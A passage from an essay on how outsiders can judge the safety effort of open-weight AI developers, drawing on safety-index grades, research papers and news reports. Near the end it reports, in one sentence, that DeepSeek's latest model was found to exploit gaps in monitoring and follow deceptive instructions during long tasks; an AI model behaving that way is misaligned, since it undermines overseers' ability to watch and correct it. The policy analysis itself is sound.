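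A second count covers whole families of models, which avoids the problem of small variants. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 open-weight families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four standards for testing open models, because existing methods were mostly designed for closed ones. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

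### Differences between open-weight developers

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, found large differences between developers. Meta had a safety framework but had published no assessment of Llama 4 against it. Mistral had published only a system for moderating what users type, and no further tests of its models' abilities.

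The Brussels researchers compare Anthropic with DeepSeek. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek had published an update to R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The researchers accept that these benchmarks don't match Anthropic's weapons tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest. But they are right that one company can publish a model that another would have withheld. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon followed OpenAI with open models of similar ability but no comparable evaluations.

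A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. The table gives the grades of five companies that have published the weights of major models.

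| Area | Meta | Z.AI | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D+ | D− | D− | F | F |
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | C− | D− | D− | F | F |
| Current harms | D− | C− | C− | D− | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | D | D− | D− |

Meta leads mainly because it has published more about its frameworks and tests. It did worse than Z.AI and Alibaba on current harms, a category that covers benchmark results and real incidents. One reviewer cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding, but that record has little to do with open weights. The order of the five companies depends a good deal on how much a reader values published documentation.

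Documents can also give a misleading picture of a developer. Z.AI helped Concordia AI write a risk framework for open-weight models but published none of its own for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mistral reportedly committed to the EU's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, yet Mistral came last in the Index.

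Some of the grades are old. DeepSeek's F predates both its December policy and the assessment it commissioned from Concordia, and Meta's D+ predates Muse Spark Open. The institute also admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, which probably hurt their grades.

The Index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. Risk thresholds rank low in the comparison above because a company can change such a promise before it has to break it, particularly when its rivals are doing the same.

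### Caution and lack of money

A developer may hold a model back out of caution or lack of money rather than because it invests in safety. Meta withheld the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 because it had not finished testing the model, so the restraint showed that some safety work was missing. A start-up may delay a release only because it has too few chips.

This objection is right about delays and withheld features, because neither requires a developer to do anything. It is much weaker against tests and filters, which require work. An outsider who wants evidence of investment should therefore ask what the developer did while it held the model back.

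Large companies cannot plausibly say that they lack the money for safety testing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that a good testing programme would cost a leading American laboratory about $25 million, based on the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, which it puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. That would be about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more that it expects training GPT-6 to cost. But the same programme would double the bill for a small developer that spends $25 million on training a model.

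Outsiders should therefore compare a developer's safety work with what it can afford. The *Deep Ignorance* team spent about $11,500 on computing to run its whole filter, so a small budget does not excuse doing nothing. The Index instead holds every company to the same standard, whatever its size. A single standard makes sense for judging danger, since a model that helps someone make a virus is just as harmful if a poor company built it, but it is a less fair measure of effort.

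Caution has value even without investment in safety testing. A small laboratory that withholds a model it cannot afford to test protects the public as much as a rich laboratory that tests the same model and then withholds it.

### Openness as a contribution to safety

Many safety researchers need model weights, so even if restraint is a sign of safety effort, publishing everything is not necessarily a sign of neglect. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that, among the studies it assessed, most of those that retrained models or examined their inner workings required access to the weights. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing except send them prompts. Outsiders could not have retrained Evo 2 to test its filter if the Arc Institute had kept it private, and nobody would have learned how easily Chameleon's image generation could be restored if its weights had been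 withheld too.

Publishing weights is therefore roughly neutral evidence of safety effort. A developer may publish them because it believes outsiders will find problems its own staff would miss. *Beyond the Binary* lists that motive alongside more commercial ones, such as getting other companies to build on the model or raising demand for the developer's other products. The Index may be slightly unfair to open models, because one of its indicators is whether a company prevents people from removing safeguards by retraining. No open-weight developer can reliably prevent that yet.

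The best reply to this objection is that developers who want to help researchers can publish more than the weights. The Arc Institute, for example, released Evo 2's training data. Thinking Machines kept its worst-case scores for Inkling private, although publishing them would have taken almost no effort. Openness does not excuse poor safeguards either. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rightly argues that developers should not leave safeguards out just because they can be removed.

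Researchers can also study a model without a public release. *Beyond the Binary* suggests giving the riskiest models only to vetted researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data. This would preserve much of the research benefit, but LLaMA leaked about a week after Meta began offering it to researchers in a similar way. For models that pose little danger, a public release is simpler and better for research.

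### Work that outsiders cannot see

Rewarding visible sacrifices could make safety worse. If customers and regulators praise developers for delaying releases, a company has a reason to announce an early release date, postpone it and call the delay a safety measure. The company may also move staff from work that protects people to work that outsiders will notice.

Computer security, for example, could suffer. A developer that withholds dangerous weights also has to stop anyone from stealing them. The Future of Life Institute says it could not assess what companies spend on protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it. A company could therefore earn praise for withholding a model while neglecting the security that makes withholding it worthwhile. The institute also concedes that it may undervalue safety culture by focusing on observable practices.

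Outsiders can also miss improvements to the model itself. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese group that reported stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model in October also found that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. Someone who looked only at DeepSeek's licence and release date would have missed both the improvement and the remaining problems.

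Outsiders can avoid much of this problem by giving developers credit for safer models rather than for what they gave up. With open weights, outsiders can test a model, retrain it as an attacker would and compare it with the developer's previous model. A developer that improved its training data would then get credit for the improvement, even if it never mentioned the work.

Outsiders cannot learn by testing the weights whether a company guards its servers or ignores staff who raise concerns. They depend on inspections and on employees who feel able to speak. In its April framework, Meta promised staff an anonymous channel and protection from retaliation, but reviewers for the Index criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Of the nine companies in the Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and both keep the weights of their best models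 private.
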